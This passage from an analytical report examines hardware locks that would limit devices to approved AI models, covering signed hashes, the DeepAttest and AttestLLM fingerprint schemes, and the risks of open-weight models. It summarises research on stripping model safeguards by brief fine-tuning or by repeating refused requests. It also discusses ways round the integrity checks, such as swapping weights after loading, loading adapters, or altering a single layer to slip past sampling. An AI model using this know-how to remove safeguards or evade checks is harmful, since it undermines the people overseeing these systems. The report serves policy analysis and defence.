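GLM-5.3, with about 753 billion parameters, needs far more memory. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, lists versions from 217 GB, with heavy loss of quality, to 1,508 GB at full precision. A reasonable 4-bit version takes 467 GB and would just fit in the largest Mac Studio, which has 512 GB and which Cornelißen prices at a little over €10,000. That price looks too low, because Tsai gives a starting price of \$5,499 with 96 GB and a surcharge of \$4,000 for 256 GB, so a machine with half the memory already costs \$9,499. A Mac journalist whom Tsai quotes expects a suitable machine to cost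 more than \$20,000. Amazon Ergo, with 1.1 trillion parameters, would need about 550 GB at 4 bits and would not fit.

The lag of three to seven months therefore applies to models that a company can run on a server and a few enthusiasts can run at home. Models that run on ordinary machines are further behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card catch up with the frontier within a year. If that still holds, a cheap home computer in December 2026 can do roughly what the best closed models could do in late 2025.

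### Whether safeguards survive

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and many closed services add filters and people who review suspicious accounts. An owner who runs the weights directly gets only the trained refusals, which are easy to remove.

Gomes summarises research on how easily a model's safeguards can be removed. In a 2024 experiment, training on as few as ten examples undid a model's safety training. AISI reported in 2025 that a few dozen examples and some minutes of further training could remove safeguards even from models whose developers had tried to make them resistant. The 2024 experiment also worked on a closed model, through the developer's fine-tuning service, so publishing the weights did not create the weakness. However, a developer can inspect what customers submit to such a service and close their accounts, and it can do neither when someone trains a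 model at home.

People often don't need to retrain a model to get past its safeguards. In AISI's 2026 tests, safeguards hardly got in the way. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past this by asking again a few times. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against Anthropic's protected models. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and benefits if customers think open models are dangerous, but their finding that the safeguards are weak agrees with AISI's tests of other open models.

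### Cyberattacks

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks in August because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and then published them. Z.ai reported that the model scored 84.5% on a test of finding known flaws, slightly above two leading closed models. It was still behind them at turning flaws into working attacks, but on one such test it scored 54.4, more than double GLM-5.2's 24.4. Cornelißen points out that both versions share the same base model, so the whole improvement came from additional training. Somebody else with the weights and enough computing power might be able to improve the model further in the same way.

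The developers of the Firefox browser publish the code of a security fix before users receive the update, so anyone who can read the fix can try to work out the flaw it repairs. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) shows that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly \$1,000 each. Skilled people could already do this, but there are few of them and they charge far more.

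Defenders can use the same models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic in the same article calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital cannot. Cornelißen mentions an open-source maintainer whose commercial model refused to analyse a flaw in the maintainer's own program. The provider's block would not have applied to a model running on the maintainer's own computer.

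Public evidence of criminals attacking people with models on their own hardware is thin. *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (Axios, June 2026) describes security researchers' fears about GLM-5.2, mainly that it makes hacking cheaper. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, predicts that criminals will direct teams of hacking agents and check on them "between trips to the coffee machine". Saxe's two actual examples come from Anthropic's reports about customers who misused Claude, a closed model, through Anthropic's service. Both may involve a closed model because such misuse is easier to detect, not because it is more common. Anthropic found those attackers because it could read what they typed, and nobody could write the same report about a model running on a criminal's own hardware.

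### Help with biological weapons

Many people fear that a model could coach an untrained person through making a dangerous virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in the largest randomised trial of its kind.

Researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area with little or no laboratory experience and gave them up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory during the summer of 2025. Seventy-six of them, chosen at random, could use the internet but not AI tools. The other 77 could use the internet and the best models then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Nobody taught the participants any biology or gave them instructions for the experiments, so they had to work out the methods and pick the right materials from a list that included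 useless ones. Their five tasks imitated the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus that is used in gene therapy. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

The main measure was whether people completed all three central tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did so, a difference that chance easily explains. People with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks and tended to get further before failing. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, though this could also be chance (P = 0.059). Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the fact and estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62.

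The models often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and beginners could not spot these errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching.

The trial is good evidence that models from mid-2025 did not turn beginners into virologists, but much weaker evidence that they made no difference. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group to finish, but so few people in either group finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial also provides little evidence about people who already have some training, who can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question.

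The result is also getting old. Open-weight models probably reached the general level of the models in the trial around the end of 2025, and because the trial had no filters, its participants were much like somebody running an unguarded model at home. But Kimi K3.1 Pro matches a closed model from September 2026, more than a year newer than most of those the participants used. Hong and colleagues warn that better models and more practised users could change the outcome, and that nobody should treat their figures as a worst case. They supplied the laboratory and the materials, though, which a real attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention, and a better model helps less with that.

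### Abusive imagery

Misuse of local models is best documented for sexual images of children. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove such material from the internet, found more than 20,000 AI-generated images posted to a single dark-web forum in one month of 2023. Its analysts examined about half of them and judged nearly 3,000 to be criminal. It warned that offenders could legally download everything they needed and then produce images offline, where no one could detect what they were doing.

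Owning the hardware matters more here than in the other cases because image models are small enough to run on an ordinary gaming card, and offenders have strong reasons to avoid online services that keep records. The victims include real children whose photographs offenders use as a starting point. Offenders need no laboratory or further skill to cause the harm.

### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the harm something adds beyond what people could already do without it. For an open-weight model, the comparison is with search engines, textbooks, closed models and older open ones. Hong and colleagues measured marginal biological risk by giving their comparison group access to the ordinary internet. For a lock on one brand of device, the comparison also covers any other computer, including a rented one, on which a blocked owner could run the same model.

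The case for worrying about local models is that their developers cannot monitor how people use them. The company behind a closed model can read requests, refuse them, ban the customer and improve its filters after each failure. Gomes observes that easy-to-use programs let people run models on home computers, outside the cloud services where such monitoring happens. The developer cannot withdraw published weights either, so the risk from a model with dangerous abilities lasts as long as those abilities remain useful to attackers.

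Running a model such as GLM-5.3 on their own hardware lets attackers avoid the refusals, records and possible bans that come with a \$20 account for a closed model. Cornelißen thinks attackers gain little from this, because anyone who can afford the hardware could have paid for the account. He is right about the cost, but a serious criminal would pay more to avoid all three.

A more convincing reply is that attackers can avoid the model developer's monitoring without owning the hardware, by renting a server by the hour and running a copy of an open-weight model on it. The rental company has their payment details, which may be false, but does not normally monitor what its customers run. Renting also suits the heaviest work. An attempt at AISI's simulated network attack could use up to 100 million tokens. One owner of an older Mac Studio, quoted by Tsai, gets about 35 tokens a second from DeepSeek-V4-Flash,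 a model meant for speed. At that rate, writing 100 million tokens would take 33 days, though real runs would be shorter because agents read much more than they write and reading is faster. AISI estimates that the same number of tokens from DeepSeek V4-Pro costs \$1.19 at the developer's advertised prices.

The effect of a lock on one brand can be written as a product:

$$\text{harm prevented} = H \times \ell \times b \times (1 - s)$$

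Here $H$ is all the harm that people do with AI models, $\ell$ is the share that they do on machines they own, $b$ is the brand's share of those machines, and $s$ is the share of blocked misuse that simply moves elsewhere. Nobody has measured these quantities. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 30% of the harm involves people's own machines, that the brand has a fifth of them and that 90% of those it blocks switch to something else. A lock that worked perfectly would then prevent

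$$0.3 \times 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.006$$

or 0.6% of the harm. If only half of them switched, the figure would be 3%. The substitution rate is likely to be high for deliberate misuse, because the alternatives cost little and a person planning a crime can choose an unlocked machine from the start. A lock would mostly catch people who already owned the device and acted on impulse.

The product leaves out the harm that the lock itself would cause. The lock would also stop a hospital's security team or the maintainer in Cornelißen's example from using unapproved models on that device, and they are less likely than criminals to look for a way round it. A writer for Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, concludes that keeping dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle" and that governments should concentrate on securing computer systems. This is persuasive for hacking,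 where defenders can repair the flaws that models find, but victims of abusive imagery cannot protect themselves this way.

The image models that offenders were using in 2023 to make abusive imagery ran on graphics cards that people already owned. Those cards still work, and a lock on new devices would not affect them. Abusive imagery otherwise looks like the best case for a lock, because it is also where $\ell$ is probably highest.

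## How can a device recognise an authorised model?

A device that runs only approved models needs a test that those models pass and all others fail. The device can test the model's files before loading them, the weights once they are in memory, or the numbers the model produces as it runs. Software companies have long used file checks. For checking a model that is already running, researchers have mostly proposed fingerprints, which are hidden patterns that the vendor trains into each approved model.

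### Signed hashes

The simplest test is to check the model against a signed hash. A model usually comes as several files, including the weights, some settings and a tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard way to cover them all with one signature. The publisher lists the hash of each file and signs the list. NVIDIA signs all the models in its NGC catalogue this way.

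Model signing helps people check whether a download is genuine, but they can ignore the result. A vendor could make the check mandatory by using a signed runtime, like the kind described earlier, that loads only models with the vendor's own signature. Gemma would then fail to load on the example machine even if Google had signed it, because Google's signature would not match the vendor's key.

Changing a single weight gives the file a new hash, so the signature no longer verifies. NIST, the US standards agency, states in its Secure Hash Standard that a change produces a different hash "with a very high probability". The chance of an exception is negligible, because SHA-256, a common hash function, has $2^{256}$ possible outputs, a number with 78 digits.

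This strictness is awkward because people often modify models. Spoczynski and Melara (2025) note in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* that fine-tuning a model, pruning it or quantising it (storing its weights at lower precision) each requires a new measurement and a new signature. A 4-bit copy of an approved model, made to save memory, would therefore be unauthorised. The check can also be too lenient, because an owner can change a model's behaviour without touching its weight file by loading an adapter, a small file of extra weights that the runtime combines with the originals. If the signature covers only the original files and the runtime does not check adapters, the altered model passes.

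Hashing a large model is also slow, because the processor has to read every byte. Gan and Ghodsi (2025) report in *Sentry* that it takes up to 26 seconds for GPT2-XL, an old language model with about 1.6 billion parameters. Spoczynski and Melara put the time for a 100 GB model at several minutes. Many people would accept that delay when they install a model, but not every time they start it. Gan and Ghodsi instead hash the model on the graphics chip as it loads, which was up to 269 times as fast as their baseline on an ordinary processor. Their software can also hash each layer (one of the model's successive stages of calculation) separately. If somebody fine-tunes only a few layers, the separate hashes can show that the others are unchanged.

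A check at loading, however fast, does not verify what runs later. Spoczynski and Melara describe attackers who wait until the processor has approved a file, then alter the weights in graphics memory before the model starts or while it is running.

A start-up check can also be easy to remove. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI that runs on phones, describes MMGuard, a tool that ties a model to one Android app. When the app starts, it checks the model's hash and stops if somebody has altered the model. The check added 50% to 69% to the start-up time, or 449 milliseconds on average, and the tool could protect 37 of 43 apps automatically. But the check runs in the app's own code, and Huang and colleagues note that an attacker can take that code apart and repackage it. The fingerprint designs avoid this weakness by running the check inside a TEE.

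### DeepAttest: a fingerprint in the weights

In *DeepAttest* (2019), Chen, Fu and colleagues proposed what they call the first method for attesting a neural network on the device that runs it. Developers were already hiding patterns in models so that they could later prove a stolen copy was theirs. *DeepAttest* uses a similar pattern so that a device can refuse any model that lacks it.

The vendor first gives each device a code of $v$ bits and stores it in the device's TEE. It then converts the code into a fingerprint. Bit $i$ of device $j$'s code, $c_{ij}$, becomes $b_{ij} = 2c_{ij} - 1$, which turns each 0 into −1 and each 1 into +1. The fingerprint of device $j$ is

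$$f_j = \sum_{i=1}^{v} b_{ij}\,u_i$$

where $u_1$ to $u_v$ are secret random vectors, each of length one and at right angles to all the others. Because of the right angles, anyone who knows these vectors can recover each bit from the fingerprint separately.

The vendor then takes a trained model and fine-tunes it to reduce the loss

$$L = L_0 + \gamma \cdot \mathrm{MSE}(f - Xw)$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

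- $L$ is the total loss, the number that training tries to make small.
- $L_0$ is the model's ordinary loss, which measures how wrong its answers are.
- $w$ is a list of $N$ numbers that the vendor gets by averaging the weights of a chosen layer over the layer's outputs.
- $X$ is a secret matrix of random numbers, with $v$ rows and $N$ columns, that condenses $w$ into $v$ numbers.
- $f$ is the fingerprint of the device that will run the model.
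- $\mathrm{MSE}$ is the mean squared error, here the average of the squared differences between $f$ and $Xw$.
- $\gamma$ sets how much the fingerprint matters compared with accuracy. It was 0.1 in the experiments.

Training can satisfy both terms because a network has far more weights than the fingerprint has bits. The experiments used 31-bit codes. A layer of an image model with 3×3 filters and 64 input channels gives $3 \times 3 \times 64 = 576$ averaged numbers, so training can meet 31 conditions on them and still have ample freedom to keep the model accurate.

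When a program tries to start a network, the device suspends it and copies the marked layers into the TEE. The TEE computes $Xw$, multiplies the result by each of the vectors $u_i$, converts the answers back into bits and compares them with the stored code. The network runs only if every bit matches. The TEE repeats the check at fixed intervals and whenever the operating system reports a change in the memory that holds the network, so swapping the weights after start-up should not work.

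Chen and colleagues illustrate this with seven devices that have seven-bit codes. The first device's code is 0010111, so its fingerprint is

$$f_1 = -u_1 - u_2 + u_3 - u_4 + u_5 + u_6 + u_7$$

If somebody starts a correctly marked model on this device, the TEE finds that $Xw$ equals $f_1$. Multiplying $f_1$ by $u_1$ gives −1, because $u_1$ times itself is 1 and $u_1$ times any of the others is 0. Doing this with all seven vectors gives −1, −1, +1, −1, +1, +1, +1. The TEE adds one to each number and halves it, which gives 0010111, and the model runs.

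The second device in the example has the code 0101101, which differs from the first device's code in four places. A model marked for the second device would produce four errors out of seven on the first, so the first would reject it. Someone who owned both devices would need a separately marked copy of the model for each.

Seven bits would be too few in practice, because if the bits of an unmarked model came out like coin tosses, one model in 128 would pass by luck. With 31 bits, about one in two billion would pass.

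The experiments covered four networks, all of which classify images:

| Network | Size | Accuracy before marking | Accuracy after marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-CNN | 1.3 MB | 99.52% | 99.66% |
| CIFAR-WRN | 2.4 MB | 91.85% | 92.03% |
| MobileNet | 8.4 MB | 85.83% | 85.75% |
| VGG16 | 276.7 MB | 91.20% | 91.23% |

The marking barely changed accuracy. With one check for every 100 images, the average time per image rose by 7.2% on an Intel processor with a TEE and by 4.4% on a graphics chip. Chen and colleagues simulated the graphics chip result because they had no graphics chip with a TEE. Running a whole network inside the processor's TEE took about twelve times as long as running it normally.

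The fingerprint covers only the marked layers, which held between 10% and 13% of each network's weights, so somebody who knew where they were could alter the rest and still pass. Chen and colleagues therefore shuffle the weights in storage, in an order known only to the vendor. If a fraction $\lambda$ of the memory blocks carries the mark, the chance that a given gap between marked blocks has room for $s$ foreign blocks in a row is $e^{-\lambda s}$. With a tenth of the blocks marked, this chance is 37% for ten blocks and 0.7% for fifty. Shuffling therefore makes it hard to insert a large piece of foreign data, but protects less against a small one.

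### Buying models from the device's maker

Chen and colleagues want to protect the hardware as the vendor's intellectual property and let the vendor control its use. They worry that customers might run "illegal or unauthorized" networks, which would hurt the vendor's commercial advantage. They state that users must buy the marked network from the device provider to pass the check.

A 2023 article about the same work, *Intellectual Property Protection of Deep Learning Systems via Hardware/Software Co-design*, sets the goal of limiting hardware to models that the provider has specified in advance. It gives three examples of what this is meant to prevent: running a competitor's model on the device, using the device after a licence has expired, and tampering with the installed model to change its predictions. Only tampering clearly threatens the person using the device. The other two harm the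 vendor, and an owner who may run only models bought from the vendor is a captive customer, which raises a question for competition law.

The vendor would also keep this power after the sale. Chen and colleagues note that the vendor can update the secret keys in the TEE after distributing the device. This is useful if a key leaks, but it would also let the vendor stop the device from accepting a model its owner had already paid for.

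### AttestLLM: a fingerprint in the activations

The largest network in the 2019 experiments took up 277 MB, whereas a language model with 8 billion parameters needs about 8 GB at 8 bits per parameter. Zhang and colleagues designed AttestLLM for models of that size on Arm processors, the kind found in most phones. TrustZone, the TEE on these processors, usually has only 10 to 32 MB of secure memory. Zhang and colleagues also argue that DeepAttest would not scale because it marks a network while training it from scratch. This seems to be a mistake, as Chen and colleagues fine-tuned networks that were already trained.

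Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker is the dishonest reseller described earlier, who knows how the fingerprinting works but does not have the secret data and cannot interfere with the TEE. They also assume that the operating system is honest, although a buyer with full control of the machine could change it. Their main purpose is again to protect the vendor's hardware as intellectual property, but they also cite the vendor's reputation, customers' trust and the danger of unsafe models.

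AttestLLM puts the fingerprint in a model's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. The vendor prepares a model in three steps before installing it.

**Allotting bits to layers.** Some layers tolerate a hidden pattern better than others. Zhang and colleagues treat a layer as sensitive if its activations reach high peaks on a sample of ordinary text, and they give it fewer bits. If there are $n$ bits in total, layer $i$ receives

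$$n_i = n \cdot \frac{1/\max|A_i|}{\sum_j 1/\max|A_j|}$$

where $\max|A_i|$ is the highest peak in layer $i$. Take a model with three layers, peaks of 2, 4 and 4, and 60 bits to place. The first layer gets 30 bits and the other two get 15 each. The experiments used an average of 20 bits per layer.

**Embedding before quantisation.** The vendor then adjusts each layer, together with a secret projection $WM_i$, to reduce

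$$\big|WM_i(M'_i(A_{i-1})) - B_i\big| + \alpha\,\|M'_i - M_i\|^2$$

Here $M_i$ is the original layer, $M'_i$ is the adjusted layer, $A_{i-1}$ is the layer's input when the model reads a set of secret sentences, and $B_i$ is the layer's bits. The first term rewards a layer whose output gives those bits after the projection. The second term penalises changes to the layer's weights, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty.

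**Embedding again after quantisation.** Quantisation rounds the weights, which damages the pattern. In a test on Llama 3 1B at 4 bits, a fingerprint embedded only before rounding kept 97% of its bits, and an eighth of the layers failed the check. The vendor can embed the fingerprint again after rounding, but ordinary training makes adjustments that are too small for rounded weights. Instead, the vendor shifts a random selection of weights in one direction and then the other, measures the error each time, and moves them whichever way reduces it. Embedding both before and after rounding recovered every bit. Embedding only after rounding did too, but Zhang and colleagues report that it damaged the model's quality more. The size of the difference is unclear because they give two perplexity figures for what appears to be the same finished model, 9.91 in this comparison and 10.92 in their main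 results. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text.

Once the device is in use, the check works as follows:

1. A timer inside the TEE calls for a check, by default after every 100 tokens the model writes.
2. The TEE picks a few layers at random, and the device copies them into protected memory.
3. The TEE decrypts the stored inputs for each of those layers, runs the layer on them and reads off the bits. Because it has these inputs, it can test layer 20 without running the first 19.
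4. If every bit is correct, the model carries on. If any bit is wrong, the TEE raises an alert and resets the device.

A hypervisor, a control program that runs beneath the operating system, supports the check. It stops the model if no answer arrives in time. It also monitors the memory assigned to the model, so that nobody can submit the approved model for checking while running another one. Finally, it gives the TEE more memory, which was 512 MB in the experiments.

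### What the AttestLLM experiments found

Zhang and colleagues tested six models with 1 to 15 billion parameters: three sizes of Llama 3, two of Qwen3, and Phi-4. They ran 4-bit and 8-bit versions of each on a board with an eight-core Arm processor, 16 GB of memory and Android 13. The pass rate was 100% for the marked models and 0% for the same models without marks.

The unmarked models still produced 55% to 81% of the correct bits, which shows why the check allows no errors. If each bit had an independent 81% chance of being right, a layer with 20 bits would pass by luck about 1.6% of the time. Four such layers would all pass about once in 15 million attempts.

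The checks made each token take 9.3% longer at 4 bits and 8.3% longer at 8 bits. Running the whole model inside the TEE added 472.8% at 4 bits and 626.3% at 8 bits. A 4-bit model that normally needs 100 milliseconds per token would therefore need about 109 with the checks and 573 inside the TEE. Most users would not notice the extra 9 milliseconds. Marking the models raised their perplexity by less than 1% on average.

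To imitate an attack, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a marked Llama 3 8B on toxic conversations. When they changed all 32 layers, every layer failed the check, although 85% of the bits were still correct. When they changed four layers, those four failed. The TEE checks only the bits, so the device would probably also reset itself if an owner fine-tuned the same model on, say, old work emails. This kind of fingerprint is therefore not much more tolerant of harmless changes than a hash.

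Zhang and colleagues do not report replacing a marked model with a completely different one, such as Gemma in place of Llama. But that should be the easiest case to detect, because none of the new model's layers would carry the fingerprint.

### The chance of escaping the check

Each round examines only a sample of layers, so a model with a few altered layers can get through by luck. Suppose that a model has $|M|$ layers, that somebody has altered $t$ of them, and that the TEE samples $k$ layers in each of $r$ rounds. Zhang and colleagues give the chance of escaping every round as

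$$P = \left(\frac{\binom{|M|-t}{k}}{\binom{|M|}{k}}\right)^{r}$$

The top of the fraction counts the samples that contain only unaltered layers, and the bottom counts all possible samples.

Zhang and colleagues use the example of Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers. The TEE samples four per round, and a conversation of 1,000 tokens has ten rounds. If somebody has altered four layers, 35,960 of the 58,905 possible samples miss all of them, so one round has a 61% chance of missing the change. The chance that all ten rounds miss it is $0.61^{10}$, or about 0.7%. They consider this low enough to detect such a model with confidence.

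An attacker who alters fewer layers is much more likely to escape detection. Each round samples 4 of the 36 layers, so an attacker who alters only one has a 32/36 chance of escaping a given round. The chance of escaping all ten rounds is $(32/36)^{10}$, or about 31%.

| Altered layers, out of 36 | Escapes 1 round | Escapes 10 rounds | Escapes 40 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 31% | 0.9% |
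| 2 | 79% | 9% | 0.007% |
| 4 | 61% | 0.7% | About 3 in a billion |
| 36 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The bottom row represents the owner who wants to run Gemma. A full replacement fails in the first round, after at most 100 tokens, so the vendor loses almost no control over owners by sampling.

Sampling is a bigger problem when the device must protect a buyer from a dishonest reseller, who might be able to hide a backdoor by changing very few layers. If one layer is altered, detection takes nine rounds on average, or about 900 tokens. The device would almost certainly discover the tampering within a day or two of ordinary use, but the buyer might have acted on several bad answers by then. The vendor can reduce this delay by checking more layers or checking more often, but either change slows the model. Sampling eight layers per round instead of four would cut the chance of one altered layer going undetected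 for ten rounds from 31% to 8%.

The formula also assumes that an altered layer always fails when the TEE checks it. This was true of the four fine-tuned layers, but a smaller change might leave all of a layer's bits intact. Chen and colleagues tested this on their own design by adding random noise to marked layers. Errors appeared at fairly low noise levels, though not at the lowest.

Hashes would remove that uncertainty. The TEE could store a hash of each layer and recompute it whenever it sampled that layer, which would reveal any change. The sampling formula would stay the same. Neither team compares its fingerprint with this simpler method; they mostly compare it with running all or part of the model in the TEE. DeepAttest's fingerprint does have some advantage, because the device can use one stored code to recognise every model the vendor later marks for it, although the vendor could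 extend a signed list of hashes in much the same way. AttestLLM lacks this advantage because its projections and stored inputs are specific to one model, so the vendor would have to send the device a second set to approve a second model.

### Designs from 2026

No paper from 2026 appears to build directly on AttestLLM. Huang and colleagues call authorisation of models on phones "underexplored" and list MMGuard as the only representative system. But several new designs deal with parts of the same problem.

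One proposal, *SILK* (Qi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), checks every weight instead of a sample. It builds small keyed checks into the quantised weights, and a circuit in the accelerator verifies them as the weights stream in from memory. The accelerator can begin calculating after a partial check, but it holds back the results until the full check is complete. For 4-bit models, perplexity rose by less than 0.4% on average. On a small Qwen model, the checks slowed the reading of weights by 0.41%, compared with 1.95% for a more conventional method. *SILK* is meant to stop people tampering with a model while it runs. If a vendor held the only key and built the accelerator to reject weights without valid checks, the same circuit could enforce an allow-list and catch altered layers that sampling might miss. The circuit has to be built into the chip, so a vendor could not add it to machines already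 sold.

*VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026) instead has the device attach a proof to each result, showing that the intended model produced it from genuine input. The system is built for microcontrollers, the tiny processors in sensors and appliances, and in a prototype it added 0.83 milliseconds, or 0.07%, to the running time. Somebody who relies on the result, such as a doctor reading a remote heart monitor, can reject it if the proof is missing or wrong. The protected part of the processor does not need to block other software, so an owner could run a different model on the device but could not pass off its answers as the approved model's. VECODI does let the approved model's provider limit how many times a customer can use it, by issuing permissions.

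*WADJET* (2026) covers the accelerators in small embedded computers. When a start signal arrives, these accelerators run whatever instructions are in their registers. One pass through the language model in the paper's experiments takes 210 separate jobs. *WADJET* proposes a hardware checkpoint that would sit on the only route to the accelerator and authorise each job as a whole. This protects against faulty or malicious instructions, such as one that writes a result to the wrong place in memory. It does not identify the model, because the jobs, like the instructions to any processor, do not show whose weights they use.

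*AEX* (2026) proposes a weaker check for models used over the internet, which works with existing services. It contrasts this check with methods such as AttestLLM, which are used to verify which code or model ran, and calls that "a stronger and often more intrusive question".

Oesch and colleagues think attestation is most useful for small devices when it is required before a device receives a model. The developer sends the model, or the key to decrypt it, only after the device shows that it is in an approved state. Like the other locks on models described earlier, this leaves the owner free to run any open-weight model.

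## How well would such a lock hold?

Zhang and colleagues designed AttestLLM to stop a reseller. A vendor that also wanted to stop owners would face people who keep the machine for years, can open it whenever they like, and risk only their own property if an attempt to break the lock goes wrong. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that work on chip security has mostly tried to protect users' secrets, whereas controls on AI chips have to treat users as possible attackers.

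### What the schemes assume about the attacker

Oesch and colleagues sort attackers by the access they have and consider which defences can help against each.

| Attacker | Access | Defences that can help |
|---|---|---|
| Query access | Chooses inputs and sees the outputs | Some locks that tie a model to its hardware |
| Software control | Controls an application, a driver or the operating system | Secure boot, TEEs, attestation |
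| Device capture | Holds the device and can examine its hardware | Secure boot and attestation; TEEs only in some cases |
| Laboratory access | Can also take the chip itself apart | Only physical protection built and tested for that purpose |

The owner of an ordinary computer controls its software and physically has the device from the first day. AttestLLM assumes a much weaker attacker, since it takes for granted that the operating system has not been compromised and that the attacker cannot reach the TEE. Zhang and colleagues say earlier attestation work made the same assumptions.

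The first problem is the assumption about the operating system. AttestLLM's hypervisor relies on the operating system to identify which memory holds the model, so the vendor has to make sure that nobody can replace or alter that system. Owners of a machine like the DGX Spark may install a different operating system, so the assumption is false from the day of purchase. A vendor who wanted to use AttestLLM against owners would have to remove that option, which would also restrict them in many ways unrelated to AI.

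The assumption about the TEE is reasonable for a reseller who handles hundreds of boxes and has little time for each, but much weaker for an owner. Oesch and colleagues write that TEEs provide no isolation against physical attacks, and that any security claim should state the attacker's budget of time, equipment and captured devices, which Zhang and colleagues don't do. In 2025, academic researchers showed that people with physical access to a server could defeat the TEEs in Intel and AMD server processors, though AttestLLM uses a different kind of TEE.

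One real strength of the design against a determined owner is still that each fingerprint belongs to a particular device. If the vendor uses different secrets in every machine, someone who extracts them from one has to repeat the work on the next. A flaw in the surrounding software is more serious for the vendor because every machine of that type shares it. One skilled person can find it and publish an exploit for everyone else to download.

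O'Gara and colleagues call hardware tamper-proof if no relevant attacker can afford to tamper with it, and tamper-resistant if the cost deters only some of them. Tamper-evident hardware can be tampered with, but an inspector will notice quickly and cheaply. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that tamper evidence is the right standard for governing AI chips, as it is for international nuclear inspections. That might work in a data centre that inspectors visit, but nobody inspects a private owner's computer, so the vendor would need hardware that resists tampering. This is hard to build for AI chips because most research on protection concerns small, low-power parts such as smart cards, and because an enclosure for an AI chip has to let out hundreds of watts of heat.

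The same report from O'Gara and colleagues borrows a scale of three adversaries. The first spends little and is very averse to discovery, the second spends more but still hides, and the third spends heavily and doesn't care about being discovered. Home owners don't fit this scale, because they have small budgets but no reason to hide what they do to their own machines. A scheme that relies on fear of discovery therefore won't deter them.

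### What the experiments tested

Zhang and colleagues conclude that AttestLLM resists three kinds of attack. They measured its resistance to only one of them.

| Attack | Support for the claim |
|---|---|
| Replacing part or all of the model | Measured: they fine-tuned four layers, then all 32, and every altered layer failed |
| Forging the fingerprint | Argued: the attacker lacks the encrypted secrets and would have to search shuffled memory |
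| Attacking the system around the TEE | Argued: a verified start-up, a timer, random sampling and the hypervisor should prevent it |

They say that forgery would require an impractical amount of searching, but they don't estimate how much computation it would take. They list safeguards against attacks on the surrounding system but don't report trying to get past any of them. Their arguments are sensible and may well be right about resellers. But each argument depends on the same assumptions about the operating system and the TEE, so they don't show much about whether the lock would hold against owners.

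Even the measured result covers a fairly undemanding case, since it shows what happens to the fingerprint when somebody fine-tunes the model in an ordinary way. Writing about a different type of protection, Oesch and colleagues make the general point that researchers should test a defence against people who know about it and adapt to it, not only against naive attacks. Nobody seems to have published such a test of AttestLLM.

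### Telling a model from other programs

Both fingerprint schemes check a model once the device has established that a program is running one. DeepAttest suspends a program that tries to start a neural network, and AttestLLM monitors the memory assigned to "the LLM program". Neither paper tests whether the device could find an unmarked model inside an unlabelled program. As explained at the start, the processor cannot tell a model from any other arithmetic. The vendor must therefore either identify models among all the programs an owner might run or refuse every program it has not approved.

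Research on monitoring data centres gives some idea of how well the first option might work. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured the electric current that one NVIDIA H200 chip drew while running seventeen open-weight language models and twenty-five other workloads. Using five-second recordings, their software distinguished training, inference (using a finished model) and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were new to it.

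This result is impressive but would not help much with a lock. The method works on unfamiliar models because the current looks similar whenever a chip does the same kind of work, so it can't show which model is running. A vendor would learn that the owner is using a language model, but not whether that model is approved. The error rate is also too high for automatic blocking. An hour contains 720 five-second periods, so a 3% error rate would mean about 22 mistakes an hour. Some would only confuse training with inference, but a computer that reset itself after even a few of them would be unusable.

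Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried the opposite approach on the same type of chip. The software learned what the current looks like when the chip is idle or answering requests with one small language model, and flagged everything that looked different. It flagged all the ordinary training in one comparison and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. That rate is tolerable if an alarm prompts an inspector to look, but if each alarm shut the machine down, permitted work would stop two or three times a day.

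Kimpson also tested the monitor with idling left off the list of permitted work, and it signalled an alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip sat idle. An owner who installed a new game or photo editor on a computer with such a monitor could expect similar alarms. The method therefore suits a machine that does a few fixed jobs.

| Device | Pick out models among all programs | Refuse every unapproved program |
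|---|---|---|
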